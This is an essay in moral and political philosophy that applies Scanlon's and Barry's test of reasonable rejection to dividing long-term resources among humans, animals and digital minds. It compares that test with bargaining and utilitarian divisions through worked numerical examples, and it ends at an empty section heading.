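# Dividing the Long-Term Future by Terms No One Could Reasonably Reject

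## The test of reasonable rejection and its two rivals

Contractualism is the view in moral and political philosophy that the right rules are those people can justify to everyone who has to live under them. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon presented its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and the British political theorist Brian Barry developed a parallel account of justice in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). Both hold that fair terms are those that no one could reasonably reject.

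Philosophers mostly apply the test of reasonable rejection to small cases, such as a rescue at sea or a broken promise. It also bears on the much larger question of how to divide the resources of the long-term future among everyone with a claim on them. The claimants may include living humans, people not yet born, animals, and digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that count morally. This contractualist approach has two rivals. One defines fair shares as those that self-interested parties would agree to in a bargain, and the other defines the right division as the one that produces the most total welfare.

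### Scanlon's formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes the test from Scanlon's book: an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". A scheme for sharing out land, energy or computing power therefore passes if nobody, whatever their position under it, would have sufficient reason to reject it after considering how the alternatives would affect other people.

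The formula applies to principles, not single acts. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a New York University colloquium in October 2025, Scanlon describes a principle as a general claim about reasons: in situations of a given kind, particular facts give anyone sufficient reason to act in a particular way. He gives several reasons for testing principles. One is that small harms add up. A single act of pollution may cost a person less than ten cents or shorten their life by less than a minute (the figures come from the British philosopher Derek Parfit), but the same person is affected by a great many such acts. Sacrifices add up too, and a trivial one may take over a person's life if a principle demands it on every occasion. People also have strong reason to want assurance about how others will treat them, which they get only if others accept a general rule. Repetition may matter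 most for a division of the future. Giving this year's surplus to whoever gains most from it might take very little from everyone else, but as a standing principle it could shut them out of every future surplus.

The word "could" distinguishes the test from a vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gratuitous cruelty is wrong even if no one objects to it, because the victim has grounds for rejecting any principle that permits it. Suikkanen's introductory chapter, *Contractualism*, also reports Scanlon's worry that some self-sacrificing people would agree to terms that are very bad for them because those terms benefit others. If their agreement settled the matter, it would be right to treat them badly. Scanlon therefore bases the test on what people could reasonably reject, even if they would in fact accept it.

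An objection, or complaint, is a person's reason for rejecting a principle because of what living under it would mean for them. People can object only on their own behalf, not for a group, and they cannot object that the universe would contain less value under the principle. Parfit called the first limit the individualist restriction and the second the impersonalist restriction. The individualist restriction matters more for dividing resources because it requires comparing objections one person at a time, without adding them across people.

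Scanlon loosens the comparison in his 2025 paper. He used to hold that a person who wants to reject a principle need consider only the strongest opposing reason. He now thinks she must consider all the opposing reasons, so their number can make her rejection unreasonable. But he still holds that a reason for rejecting a principle must belong to one individual, so a thousand minor grievances do not combine into a major one. Critics still dispute this restriction, especially when many people are affected.

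People can object to a rule on grounds other than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns a burden by race with one that assigns the same burden at random. The person who bears the burden is no worse off materially under the racist rule, but she can object that it shows her no respect as a person. A digital mind might have the same kind of objection if it received a smaller share merely because it ran on silicon, even if that share were enough to live on.

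The objections do have to be generic. Suikkanen explains that one first works out what sort of lives people would lead under each set of principles, and then which burdens anyone leading such a life would have reason to object to. These burdens include physical harm, poverty, ill health, an inability to trust others and a lack of free choice, but not the frustration of one individual's particular tastes. Someone who would go hungry under a proposed division has an objection that anybody in her place would share, whereas wanting to own a moon is not by itself grounds for objecting. This restriction is convenient when many of the claimants do not yet exist, since nobody can know their tastes, but we can say something about what hunger or confinement would be like for them.

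The test would fail if each party rejected every principle that burdened them. Scanlon therefore stipulates that anyone considering whether to reject a principle also aims to find principles that others could not reasonably reject. "Reasonable" here refers only to what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of reasons, which here includes other people's reasons as well as her own. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I have to withdraw my objection. On Suikkanen's account, a person can reasonably reject a set of principles if there is an alternative to which no one has an equally serious objection. The terms no one can reasonably reject are therefore those whose strongest individual objection is weaker than the strongest individual objection to any alternative.

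### Barry's narrower use of the test

Barry took the test over from an essay that Scanlon published in 1982, and he applied it to justice alone. Scanlon's subject is what people owe to each other generally, which takes in promises, rescue and privacy. Barry's is the rules by which a society distributes rights and resources. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, finds three premises underneath Barry's version:

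- human beings are fundamentally equal in moral terms;
- anyone who defends an inequality must be able to justify it to those who get least;
- telling people who do badly under a policy that others do very well under it does not justify it to them.

A system that benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent fails Barry's test. The first premise is about human beings, so anyone who applies the test to digital minds or animals has to argue for extending it.

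Horton, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (1996), notes other differences. Barry treats "could not reasonably reject" and "could reasonably accept" as interchangeable, while Scanlon thinks the choice of words matters. Barry also frequently appeals to how many people would object, which Horton thinks threatens the logic of the whole test. The number of objectors had no role in Scanlon's approach at the time. Despite these differences, both versions apply to the division of long-run resources. It falls within Barry's subject because it is a distribution, and within Scanlon's because it is something that some people do to others.

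Neither philosopher relies heavily on the idea of a contract. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon writes that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific theory and another to call it "contractualism". He does not regret offering the theory, though he now sees serious problems in it. He somewhat regrets the name, though he has not thought of a better one, because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. In his view, it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. Barry's position was similar. Cross reads him as treating the imagined agreement as a useful way to organise an argument that one could make without it. Barry (1996) discussed whether the device was necessary or merely useful in *Contractual Justice*, a reply to his critics. This matters for the long-term future because most of those affected could never take part in an agreement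 but may still have reasons to accept or reject principles.

### Bargaining, total welfare and the veil of ignorance

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Two parties, A and B, have 100 units of resources to divide. If they fail to agree, A will seize 70, B will keep 10, and the fight will destroy the other 20. Each needs 30 for a decent life. A gets slightly more welfare than B from each unit.

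Contractarianism, which Barry calls justice as mutual advantage, holds that fair terms are those self-interested parties would accept in a bargain. It goes back to Thomas Hobbes, and its most prominent modern defender is David Gauthier. The parties start from the disagreement point, which is what each would have without an agreement, and divide the gains from cooperating. Here the gain is the 20 units that a fight would destroy. If they split it evenly, A ends up with 80 and B with 20, which is less than B needs. A division of 70 to 30 would suit B better but would leave A no better off than fighting. In *Theories of Justice*, Barry contrasted this idea of justice with the idea of impartiality, and he later argued that a bargain gives people too little motive to keep to it. Scanlon objects that the justification is not "interactive", because other people's reasons count for a party only if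 she happens to care about them or they can affect her. He makes this point mainly against Gerald Gaus, who held that every citizen must have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule at all. Scanlon argues that this condition lets a single person who thinks the needy are undeserving block a requirement to help them.

Utilitarians would give A everything, because they treat welfare as the only thing of value in itself and favour whatever produces the most of it, and in this case each unit produces slightly more welfare in A's hands. They also add up gains and losses across people. In a well-known example of Scanlon's, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, during the World Cup final, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and millions of viewers would each lose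 a little enjoyment. In Suikkanen's telling, a classical utilitarian must add these losses up and leave Jones where he is. Someone using Scanlon's test compares Jones's objection with that of any one viewer, and stops the broadcast. Even when the two views agree about what to do, they can differ about why, because a utilitarian adds up the good that a principle would bring about, while a contractualist looks for a justification to give to each person.

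The American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract in political philosophy, had the parties choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. Because nobody there knows who they are, self-interest alone leads each of them to consider everyone. In Scanlon's and Barry's versions, the parties know their own circumstances and consider others because they want to justify themselves to one another.

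In the case of A and B, B could reasonably reject both the bargain and the utilitarian division, because each leaves B without enough for a decent life. A's objection to a division of 70 to 30 is weaker, because A would still have more than twice what a decent life requires. A's ability to win a fight is irrelevant. Whether B could also reject 70 to 30 in favour of equal shares is a harder question, which depends on how much weight A's small advantage in turning resources into welfare should have. If that advantage were a thousandfold, A's objection would be hard to call weak.

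### Beings that gain far more than anyone else

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, used such a being in 1974 to argue against utilitarianism. His utility monster gets "enormously greater sums of utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everything to it, including the rest of humanity.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could make the thought experiment a practical matter. They consider "utility monster" pejorative and prefer "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than a human's even when they were no stronger. They also argue that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism. Someone who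 thinks it would be wrong to kill or rob humans for the sake of a super-beneficiary may still have to concede that it has the better claim to state aid or unowned natural resources. Contractualists cannot easily dismiss this problem, since they too give more weight to stronger objections.

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary. For a test that compares people one at a time, it matters whether each way strengthens one mind's claim or increases the number of minds with claims.

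| Route | How it works | Main effect on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Exact copies are quick and cheap to make | More claimants |
| Cost of living | Hardware and virtual goods cost less than bodies, housing and transport | More claimants, and more life for each |
| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experience into a calendar year | Stronger claim |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure fills more of life, without boredom or tolerance | Stronger claim |
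| Hedonic range | Pleasures exceed anything a human brain can produce | Stronger claim |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants cost almost nothing to satisfy | More claimants |
| Preference strength | Wants are stronger than any human's | Stronger claim |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Knowledge, friendship or achievement reach superhuman levels | Stronger claim |
| Mind scale | Very large or very small minds yield more welfare for their cost | Either |

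Speed is the clearest way for one mind to acquire a very strong claim. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one human year. An existing mind that has been running slowly can also gain this way if it is sped up, so the gains do not depend on creating anyone new.

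Their argument for more intense feeling relies on evolution, and they acknowledge that it is more speculative. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain, so selection for extreme pain was stronger than selection for extreme pleasure. Someone designing minds would not have to keep that imbalance.

Preference strength is the most awkward of the routes. In the standard mathematical treatment, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant changes none of its choices, so the strength of a preference is meaningful only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Comparing preference strength between agents requires a common scale, and some proposed scales give every agent an equal say, which mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this type. The requirement of generic reasons is another obstacle,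 because a strong wish for something that others in the same position would have no reason to want does not by itself count as an objection.

Copying, by contrast, increases the number of minds without changing each one's claim, and a copied population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Easily satisfied preferences belong with copying because they also produce a large total of welfare only through large numbers of minds. A mind that wants only to have a certain red button pressed once has no complaint left after somebody presses it. If a mind's welfare rises more slowly with its size than the resources needed to build it, resources produce the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds, and if welfare rises faster, in a few giant ones.

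Nobody has measured any of this. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably built machines could be conscious. Their argument relies on the number of separate routes, since several could fail and still leave others open.

One of their own examples shows why the division matters in practice. An energy budget could support either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is worth the same to each of them, a utilitarian weighs 120 months of digital life against one month of human life. Someone comparing individuals weighs one mind's year against the human's month, a ratio of 12 to 1. If the same energy could support ten million digital minds for a year, the utilitarian's ratio would be a million times larger, but the ratio between individuals would still be 12 to 1. Scanlon's 2025 revision would give the extra minds some weight when the human objects to a principle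 that favours them, but they still could not pool their claims into an objection of their own. A single fast mind would not need to pool claims. If it would live a thousand subjective years on a year's supply of energy, it loses a thousand years when the energy goes elsewhere, and the individualist restriction does not reduce that loss, because it falls entirely on one individual.

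## Setting out the options and keeping bargaining power out

Anyone who applies the test has to compare what a fast mind would lose under one rule with what the other claimants would lose under the alternatives. The first step is therefore to identify the resource and the parties, list the principles that might govern the division, and work out how each party would live under each principle.

In an invented example, a human and a digital mind must divide 100 units of energy a year, and whatever rule they adopt will govern every future year. For simplicity, each counts as a single individual. The human gets welfare of 10√x from x units a year, and the digital mind gets 100√x. Because of the square root, extra units matter less the more a party already has, so four times the energy brings only twice the welfare. The digital mind is a super-beneficiary because it gets ten times as much welfare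 as the human would from the same share. A party with no energy has no welfare, which in practice means that it dies or never runs.

If the parties fail to agree, they fight. The human side would keep 64 units, the digital mind would keep 4, and the fighting would destroy the other 32. This outcome, the disagreement point, would leave the human with a welfare of 80 and the mind with a welfare of 200.

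### Dividing the hundred units by welfare, by bargain and equally

A utilitarian chooses the division with the greatest total welfare. If the human has x units of energy and the mind has y, one more unit adds about 5/√x to the human's welfare and about 50/√y to the mind's. Moving energy to whoever gains more from it raises the total, so the total peaks where these amounts are equal. That happens when √y is ten times √x, so the mind, which gets ten times as much welfare from the same energy, receives a hundred times as much energy. Since x and y add up to 100, the human gets 100/101, or about 0.99 of a unit, and the mind gets about 99.01. The human's welfare is then about 10, an eighth of what the human would get from a fight.

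Two self-interested bargainers would never settle there. The human would refuse anything below 64 units and the mind anything below 4, so any bargain has to give the human between 64 and 96. In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose one point in such a range. Work out how much each party gains over the disagreement point, multiply the two gains together, and choose the division with the largest result, which economists call the Nash product. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

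- no other available outcome would be better for both parties;
- parties in identical positions get identical treatment;
- measuring one party's welfare on a different scale does not change the answer;
- removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the answer either.

In this case the product is (10√x − 80) × (100√y − 200), which simplifies to 1,000 × (√x − 8) × (√y − 2). It is largest where √x(√x − 8) equals √y(√y − 2). With 100 units to share, that gives the human about 82 and the mind about 18. Evenly splitting the 32 units that peace would save gives totals of 80 and 20 and a slightly smaller product, 2,334 rather than 2,367. Starting from the even split, moving two units from the mind to the human raises the human's gain by about 12 per cent and lowers the mind's by about 9 per cent.

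The simplified formula also shows that the bargain leaves out how much welfare each party gets from energy. The 10 and the 100, which measure this, have merged into a multiplier that doesn't affect where the product peaks. If both parties could expect the same number of units from a fight, each would get 50, however efficiently the mind turned energy into welfare. The human gets more than 50 only because it could expect more units from a fight.

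The remaining option, equal division, gives the human welfare of about 71 and the mind about 707. A self-interested human would reject this too, since the human would have 80 after a fight.

| Outcome | Human's units | Mind's units | Human's welfare | Mind's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 64 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Nash bargain | 82 | 18 | 91 | 425 | 515 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 71 | 707 | 778 |
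| Greatest total welfare | 1 | 99 | 10 | 995 | 1,005 |
| Nash bargain, conflict outcome reversed | 18 | 82 | 42 | 905 | 948 |

(All figures are rounded, so some totals differ by one from the sum of their parts.)

In the last row, the digital mind has become the stronger party and would keep 64 units in a fight, while the human would keep 4. This reverses the bargain, and the human's welfare drops from 91 to 42. Both parties still need and enjoy energy as much as before, and equal division and the welfare-maximising division do not change.

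The choice of bargaining formula makes much less difference. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier measured each party's gain as a proportion of the most that party could have gained, and chose the outcome that makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. If bargaining starts from the original fight, his rule gives the human about 81.6 units and the mind about 18.4. But Gauthier would not have accepted this fight as the starting point, because he held, adapting a condition from John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain gains they made by worsening someone else's position. That rules out plain seizure, but it does little for a party that could produce nothing on its own and has nothing to trade.

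### Barry's case against threat advantage

A party has a threat advantage in a bargain if it would lose less than the other side from a breakdown in talks. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. That claim needs an argument, because wage settlements and trade agreements often reflect threat advantage.

Barry set out to give one in *Theories of Justice*, which opens with a case of noxious neighbours and compares Nash's solution with one by the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. As Pelligra retells the case in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, one neighbour wants silence and the other likes loud music. Suppose the noisy one has more time, energy and money to outlast the other in a quarrel. Almost any settlement is better for both than a daily war, but its terms will depend on who could hold out longer.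 Pelligra gives present-day parallels, such as a tenant who accepts a damp flat because the alternative is sleeping in a car. In another, a declining town with few other prospects accepts a polluting factory, while the company could choose among dozens of sites. Both agreements are voluntary and leave each side better off, but neither fact shows that the terms are fair. On Pelligra's reading, Barry concluded that a theory that starts from such inequalities can be used to describe how the world works, but not to decide how it ought to work.

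Barry instead defined justice as what rational people would agree to under conditions that "do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage". Nielsen (1994) quotes this definition in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality* and sets out two problems with mutual advantage that follow from Barry's book and related work.

One problem with mutual advantage is that it leaves out people who have nothing to offer. Nielsen's examples are young children, people with severe intellectual disabilities, the utterly powerless and future generations. Self-interested bargainers have no reason to include them, because they can't retaliate against people who harm or neglect them. On this view, they have no rights, and the powerful may choose to be kind to them but have no duties towards them.

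The hundred-unit case shows how this would work for a digital mind. Suppose the mind could not resist, and the human could take all 100 units without losing any in the process. An agreement would then save nothing, so the mind would get nothing. A single unit would give it welfare of 100 and lower the human's welfare by only about 0.5, but the mind has no way to extract it. If shutting the mind out would use up 4 units, leaving the human with 96, the Nash bargain would give the mind about 1.3 units. Its share depends on how much trouble it can cause. People born three hundred years from now cannot cause the present generation any trouble, however much they stand to lose.

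Nielsen argues that a very harsh bargain would be unjust even if it benefited both sides. A defender of mutual advantage might reply that such bargains are never advantageous, because the weak would not keep to them. Nielsen argues that this does not answer his objection, and he also calls it a chancy empirical claim. People who face starvation may settle for subsistence wages, or even sell themselves into slavery, and a dominant group may be secure enough to enforce such terms for a long time.

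The other problem is that the terms last only as long as the balance of power. In the passage that Nielsen quotes, Barry points out that if the terms did not reflect bargaining power, those with more power than their share reflected "would have an incentive to seek to upset it". The same incentive arises when terms that once reflected the balance of power no longer do. Suppose the human and the digital mind sign a treaty at 82 units to 18, and the mind later becomes strong enough to reverse the outcome of a fight. The old terms would then give it 64 fewer units a year than a new bargain would. Among humans, shifts of power on this scale usually take generations, but they could come much faster with digital minds, which can multiply as quickly as somebody can supply the hardware.

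Barry's objection to mutual advantage goes beyond changes in the balance of power. According to Cross, he asked three questions of any theory of justice: what motive people have to behave justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how those two answers fit together. He thought mutual advantage failed on the third. Self-interest leads people to make the agreement, but also to break it whenever they can get away with it. A self-interested person wants everyone else to comply so that she gets the benefits of cooperation, but she needs a separate reason to comply herself.

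Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry when discussing how to compare the strength of different beings' preferences. They point out that giving every agent an equal say may not provide a basis for cooperation that everyone accepts, because powerful agents with good alternatives get the same weight as agents that have neither. Setting the weights by hypothetical bargaining would avoid this problem, and would also stop super-beneficiaries from getting more than their bargaining power could secure. But they think this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and it offers no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable however little bargaining power the vulnerable have.

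Bargaining protects the human from a super-beneficiary only while the human is stronger. In the hundred-unit case, it then limits the digital mind to 18 units, where a utilitarian would give it 99, which may appeal to anyone worried about super-beneficiaries. But if the mind wins the arms race, the same method reduces the human to 18 units, and a human who relied on it earlier would find it hard to complain.

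### Replies from Gauthier, Wolff and Weale

Gauthier denied that self-interest makes agreements unstable. In Cross's account, he argued that people do best over the long run if others see them as trustworthy, and that the surest way to appear trustworthy is to be trustworthy. A self-interested person therefore has reason to become someone who keeps agreements. This argument is persuasive where the parties deal with each other repeatedly, can detect a breach and can choose to deal with someone else. It is less persuasive where one side no longer needs the other's cooperation, and it does not apply to people not yet born, who cannot refuse to deal with a generation that has already died. It also does not help anyone who was left out of the agreement from the start.

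Cross is not sure that Barry should have argued from stability. Whether enough people would keep their agreements is an open factual question, and it seems odd to decide what justice is by asking whether a particular arrangement would last. In a related criticism, the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff accepted that a society based on mutual advantage might be unstable, but pointed out that instability matters only if breaches are widespread and accumulate, which depends on circumstances. He also thought Barry's three requirements were arbitrary, and asked why a theory of justice should have to say anything about motives.

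Cross answers on Barry's behalf that we expect justice to take people beyond their own interests. People pursue those interests without a theory of justice, and a scheme that only helps them do so more efficiently does not take them beyond self-interest. Barry did call mutual advantage a "kind of justice", because it puts some limits on what people do. Cross treats this as conceding only that the word "justice" can be stretched to cover mutual advantage.

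In *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* (1996), Wolff matched Barry's three models of justice (mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality) to the three adjectives in his title. He then asked the wider question of what these theories are competing for, as well as whether Barry had described them properly, whether the competition can be won on Barry's grounds, and whether a single theory ought to win. To the last question, he answered that keeping all three has advantages.

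Cross describes reciprocity, the least familiar of the three, as a variant of mutual advantage in which people also want to act fairly. Barry rejected reciprocity because terms based on mutual advantage can be unfair, and a wish to be fair cannot motivate anyone to support unfair terms.

Wolff's pluralism has some appeal in a world with many sorts of claimant. Humans and digital minds that trade with one another might reasonably settle many matters by bargaining, while another principle governs what both owe to animals or future people. But a pluralist still needs a way to choose between two models that apply to the same case and give different answers. In the hundred-unit case, the models assign 32 of the units to different parties, and the human has an obvious interest in choosing the model that follows bargaining power.

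Barry replied to Wolff and other critics in the same year as Wolff's article, in what his subtitle called a modest defence. He asked whether he needed the contract at all, whether his form of it was the only justifiable one, and whether it had the implications he had claimed. He also accepted a distinction drawn by another critic, Simon Caney. One can hold that terms are just because no one could reasonably reject them, or only that the just terms are the same as those no one could reasonably reject. Barry took the second view. If he was right, the imagined agreement cannot be what makes it unjust to exploit a threat, so the reason for keeping bargaining power out must come from the premises behind the agreement.

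Albert Weale, a British political theorist, tried to avoid the choice. In *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013), he argued that a contract for mutual advantage can produce fairly egalitarian principles. *Just Returns?* (Weale 2015), his reply to critics, describes the book as deriving "tender-hearted conclusions from tough-minded premises". The people making his contract look after their own interests. They are not behind a veil of ignorance and have no special wish to justify themselves to others. He models them on communities that share a resource and have to agree on quotas to avoid exhausting it. His conclusions include equal access to productive capital and a highly developed welfare state.

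The essential assumption is that the parties have roughly equal power. Castiglione (2015), in *The Logic of Social Cooperation for Mutual Advantage*, names rough bargaining equality as one of the theory's three foundations, alongside mutual advantage and cautious, deliberative rationality. Weale supports it with John Stuart Mill's remark that the ancient republics, the first communities to live under a law other than force, consisted of people "of not very unequal strength". In the hundred-unit case, the assumption would replace the actual fight with an imagined one in which each side kept the same amount, so the Nash bargain would be 50 to 50.

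This reconciliation is neat, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal power. Matravers (2015), in *Justice and Constructivism*, is sympathetic to mutual advantage but argues that Weale's commitment to equality comes from outside his construction. Weale replies that equal bargaining power is not itself a moral idea. He explains justice by what people would accept if their power were equal, just as physicists explain heat by the movement of molecules. He adds that the theory covers societies where power is unequal, because it explains what is unjust about them.

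That defence works as an account of what the word "justice" means. It gives the stronger party no reason to act on it. A human who could keep 64 units by fighting can agree that equals would split the energy evenly, and then point out that the mind is not an equal. Weale concedes that a contractarian ought not to have a clear conscience until someone has connected the requirements of justice to the motives of rational agents. He welcomes three ways of doing this that Matravers had proposed, and illustrates them:

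- The powerful may want stability, as Bismarck did when he introduced social insurance in imperial Germany.
- Prudent people know that they will be ill or old one day, so a welfare state insures them too.
- People depend on one another in ways that make everyone vulnerable, and rising health costs in the United States, for example, hurt people at every level of income.

These suggestions are plausible for citizens of one country but carry over poorly to the long-term future. A healthy person can expect to grow old, but nobody alive today can expect to join a later generation or become an animal, and few people expect to become a digital mind. Insurance gives people no reason to look after those whose place they will never occupy. *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* (2017) goes further, arguing against Weale that mutual advantage and impartiality are incompatible and that Barry's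 position is preferable to Gauthier's.

### Whether the exclusion of power is argued for or assumed

Barry faced much the same charge as Weale. Cross reports that Barry took Matravers to think that Barry's theory could stand up to mutual advantage only with a substantial commitment to the fundamental equality of human beings. Barry agreed. His theory sets out what follows if people accept that equality, and he did not claim to derive it from anything else. He also dismissed as absurd the demand that a theory of justice should force people to behave justly whatever they believe or want.

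Barry did offer some defence of this premise. His opponents held that pursuing one's own interests is obviously rational, while caring about whether one's actions are impartially justifiable is not. Nielsen reports that Barry thought this was pure assertion, and that one could fairly reply with the counter-assertion that both are equally rational. Barry admitted that he could not prove this, but in support he cited the nearly universal human habit of defending actions by something other than an appeal to power. Nielsen agrees that a person can put her own interests first, or act on principles that give equal weight to everyone's interests, without making a logical mistake. On this account, neither position is more rational than the other. That is less than a defender of impartiality might want, but it means that a contractarian cannot claim to be the only one who has avoided moral assumptions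 and relied on reason alone.

Contractarians have tried to break the draw by deriving impartial results from self-interest. *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract* addresses the common complaint that they cannot show, without moral assumptions, that rational individuals would divide the gains from cooperation impartially. It argues that they can answer this complaint once their question is clear. Even if this argument succeeds, it applies only to the gains from cooperation, which in the hundred-unit case are the 32 units that a fight would destroy. Dividing those impartially would not redistribute the 64 units that the human could hold by force or the 4 that the mind could hold.

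Scanlon gives a fuller defence in his 2025 paper by separating two questions that a moral theory has to answer. The question of content is what makes actions right or wrong. The question of acceptance is why people should treat those standards as normally overriding, both in what they do and in what they can demand of others. Gauthier can readily answer the question of acceptance, since everyone has some reason to keep terms that benefit them. Scanlon answers that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify in light of everyone's reasons, so he wants justification to be interactive, with each person weighing other people's reasons as well as her own.

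The hundred-unit case shows the difference. The human objects to equal division because it brings welfare of 71 and a fight would bring 80. Under Gaus's condition that everyone must have reason to prefer a rule to no rule, this objection can be decisive. Without a rule there would be a fight, so a human who cares nothing for digital minds could veto any division that gave the human less than 64 units. Gaus lets people count any reasons that follow from their own values, including moral ones, as long as others can make sense of them. A human who did care about digital minds might therefore accept less, but the mind's share would then depend on whether the human cared.

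Scanlon's approach treats "each side keeps what it can hold by force" as one more principle that its supporters must justify to whoever does worse under it, rather than as a fixed starting point. This principle would leave the digital mind with welfare of 200, compared with 707 under equal division. The human's ability to win explains why the human would do well under the principle, but gives the mind no reason to accept it. The human can still object to the kind of life that 50 units allow, and the mind must take that objection as seriously as the human takes the mind's. How the objections compare depends on what each party stands to gain and lose, regardless of who would win a fight.

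Scanlon does not claim that this settles the matter from neutral ground. Gaus also believes in justifying rules to everyone, and he thinks respect for persons requires his own condition. Scanlon asks how that condition respects the people in need whose claims it lets others dismiss. He grants that a view about what counts as a good answer to the question of acceptance is "in a broad sense a moral view", one about how we have reason to want to live with others. He calls claims about reasons the bedrock, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand", and does not see how anyone could go deeper.

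So excluding bargaining power is a moral premise, though one supported by arguments. The cases of slavery and starvation wages show what follows if bargaining power is allowed to count. Scanlon's distinction explains why a threat is the wrong kind of reason if one wants to justify oneself to others. These arguments don't compel someone without that wish to change her mind. A party strong enough to ignore everyone else, whether a human government or a digital mind, might have no such wish.

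Scanlon acknowledges that weighing everyone's reasons tends to produce very demanding requirements. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who concludes that comparing the objections of those who need help with those of the people who would have to give it leads to an exceedingly demanding principle of aid. Gauthier and Gaus require less because they do not weigh other people's reasons in this way. In the hundred-unit case, Gaus's condition lets a human who cares nothing for digital minds insist on at least 64 units, as long as the human is the stronger party. Under Scanlon's approach, the human loses that protection and has to answer the objections of a claimant that gets ten times as much welfare from any given share.

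Bargaining power still matters to anyone deciding what to do. If the human really would fight, the digital mind would be prudent to accept 18 units, because the alternative is 4. Nielsen thinks mutual advantage theories can offer only this kind of prudential advice. The mind's acceptance would not show that the human was entitled to 82, and the mind could fairly ask for better terms at any time, even if it had grown no stronger.

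## Deciding whose objections count when some cannot speak

Both parties in the hundred-unit case could argue about their shares, but many of those with a possible claim on long-run resources cannot. A prisoner, or a digital mind with no way to send messages, may reason perfectly well but have no way to make objections heard. Animals feel pain and pleasure but cannot weigh the reasons for and against a principle, and simple digital minds may be like them. Designers could also build digital minds that agree to any terms they are offered. All of these beings could exist when the resources are divided, unlike people not yet born, whose claims raise further problems.

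### Reasoning parties whom nobody hears

Suppose someone proposes giving 50 units of energy a year to each of two humans and none to a digital mind that reasons as well as they do. The mind's owner has disconnected it from every network, so it never learns of the proposal. A bargain would give it nothing, but a contractualist considers how the proposal would affect it. The mind would stop running permanently, although either human could give it some energy and lose little. Anyone in its position would have a strong reason to object, so the proposal fails.

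Whether a mind can speak makes no difference, because the test is what it could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about future people, who cannot bargain with the living, and it applies equally to anyone alive whom nobody can reach. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) reports Matthew Talbert's related observation that ordinary adults often fail to think through the principles they live under, so Scanlon's question is what they could reject if they were thoughtful enough. In Talbert's view, contractualists already treat people as their own trustees.

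Consulting people can still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which officials must either warn the public about a danger or hide it. More people will be harmed if the officials give the warning, including a woman called Curious, whose impulsive curiosity means that a warning puts her at greater risk. Contractualists still favour the warning, partly because everyone has reason to object to officials hiding information they think the public cannot handle. The disconnected mind could make a similar objection to its owner, because it has lost any chance to take part in a decision about its own life, as well as its energy.

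### Scanlon's two options for beings that cannot weigh reasons

Animals are a harder case because they may have no objections at all. As Suikkanen explains, having a reason to object seems to require the ability to judge how strong different considerations are and the ability to make the objection, and animals have neither. On Elmore's reading of *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon draws the line at "judgment-sensitive attitudes", meaning attitudes for which it makes sense to ask someone's reasons, such as beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. Elmore explains this line with an idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A dog that has learned to treat a particular stranger as hostile has a reason for what it does, but it cannot ask whether the reason is a good one, and nobody can justify a principle to a creature that cannot do this.

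Scanlon uses "wrong" in a broad sense for any conduct open to serious moral objection, and in a narrower sense for conduct that wrongs somebody. On his view, needlessly hurting an animal is wrong in the broad sense, because pain is bad, but it does not wrong the animal. He admits that torturing an animal can seem worse than this implies, as though the torturer should feel guilty towards the animal itself.

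Scanlon offers two ways to deal with the problem. Contractualists can leave animals to another part of morality, or they can imagine a trustee for each animal who rejects principles on its behalf. He allows trustees but does not endorse them, and Elmore finds two reasons for this in the book. Trustees would object only to pain, which the broad sense of "wrong" already covers, so they would change little in practice. Scanlon also thinks the moral status of humans, including infants and people with severe disabilities, differs significantly from that of animals.

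In his 2025 paper, Scanlon still prefers to leave animals to another part of morality. He argues that only rational beings can live together on terms they can justify to one another, and that there is no need to "strain, implausibly" to bring other animals into that relationship. What happens to animals can still give people reasons that it would be morally objectionable to ignore. He says he has no account of this wider part of morality, though he does not believe utilitarianism is the correct one.

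### A division with and without a trustee

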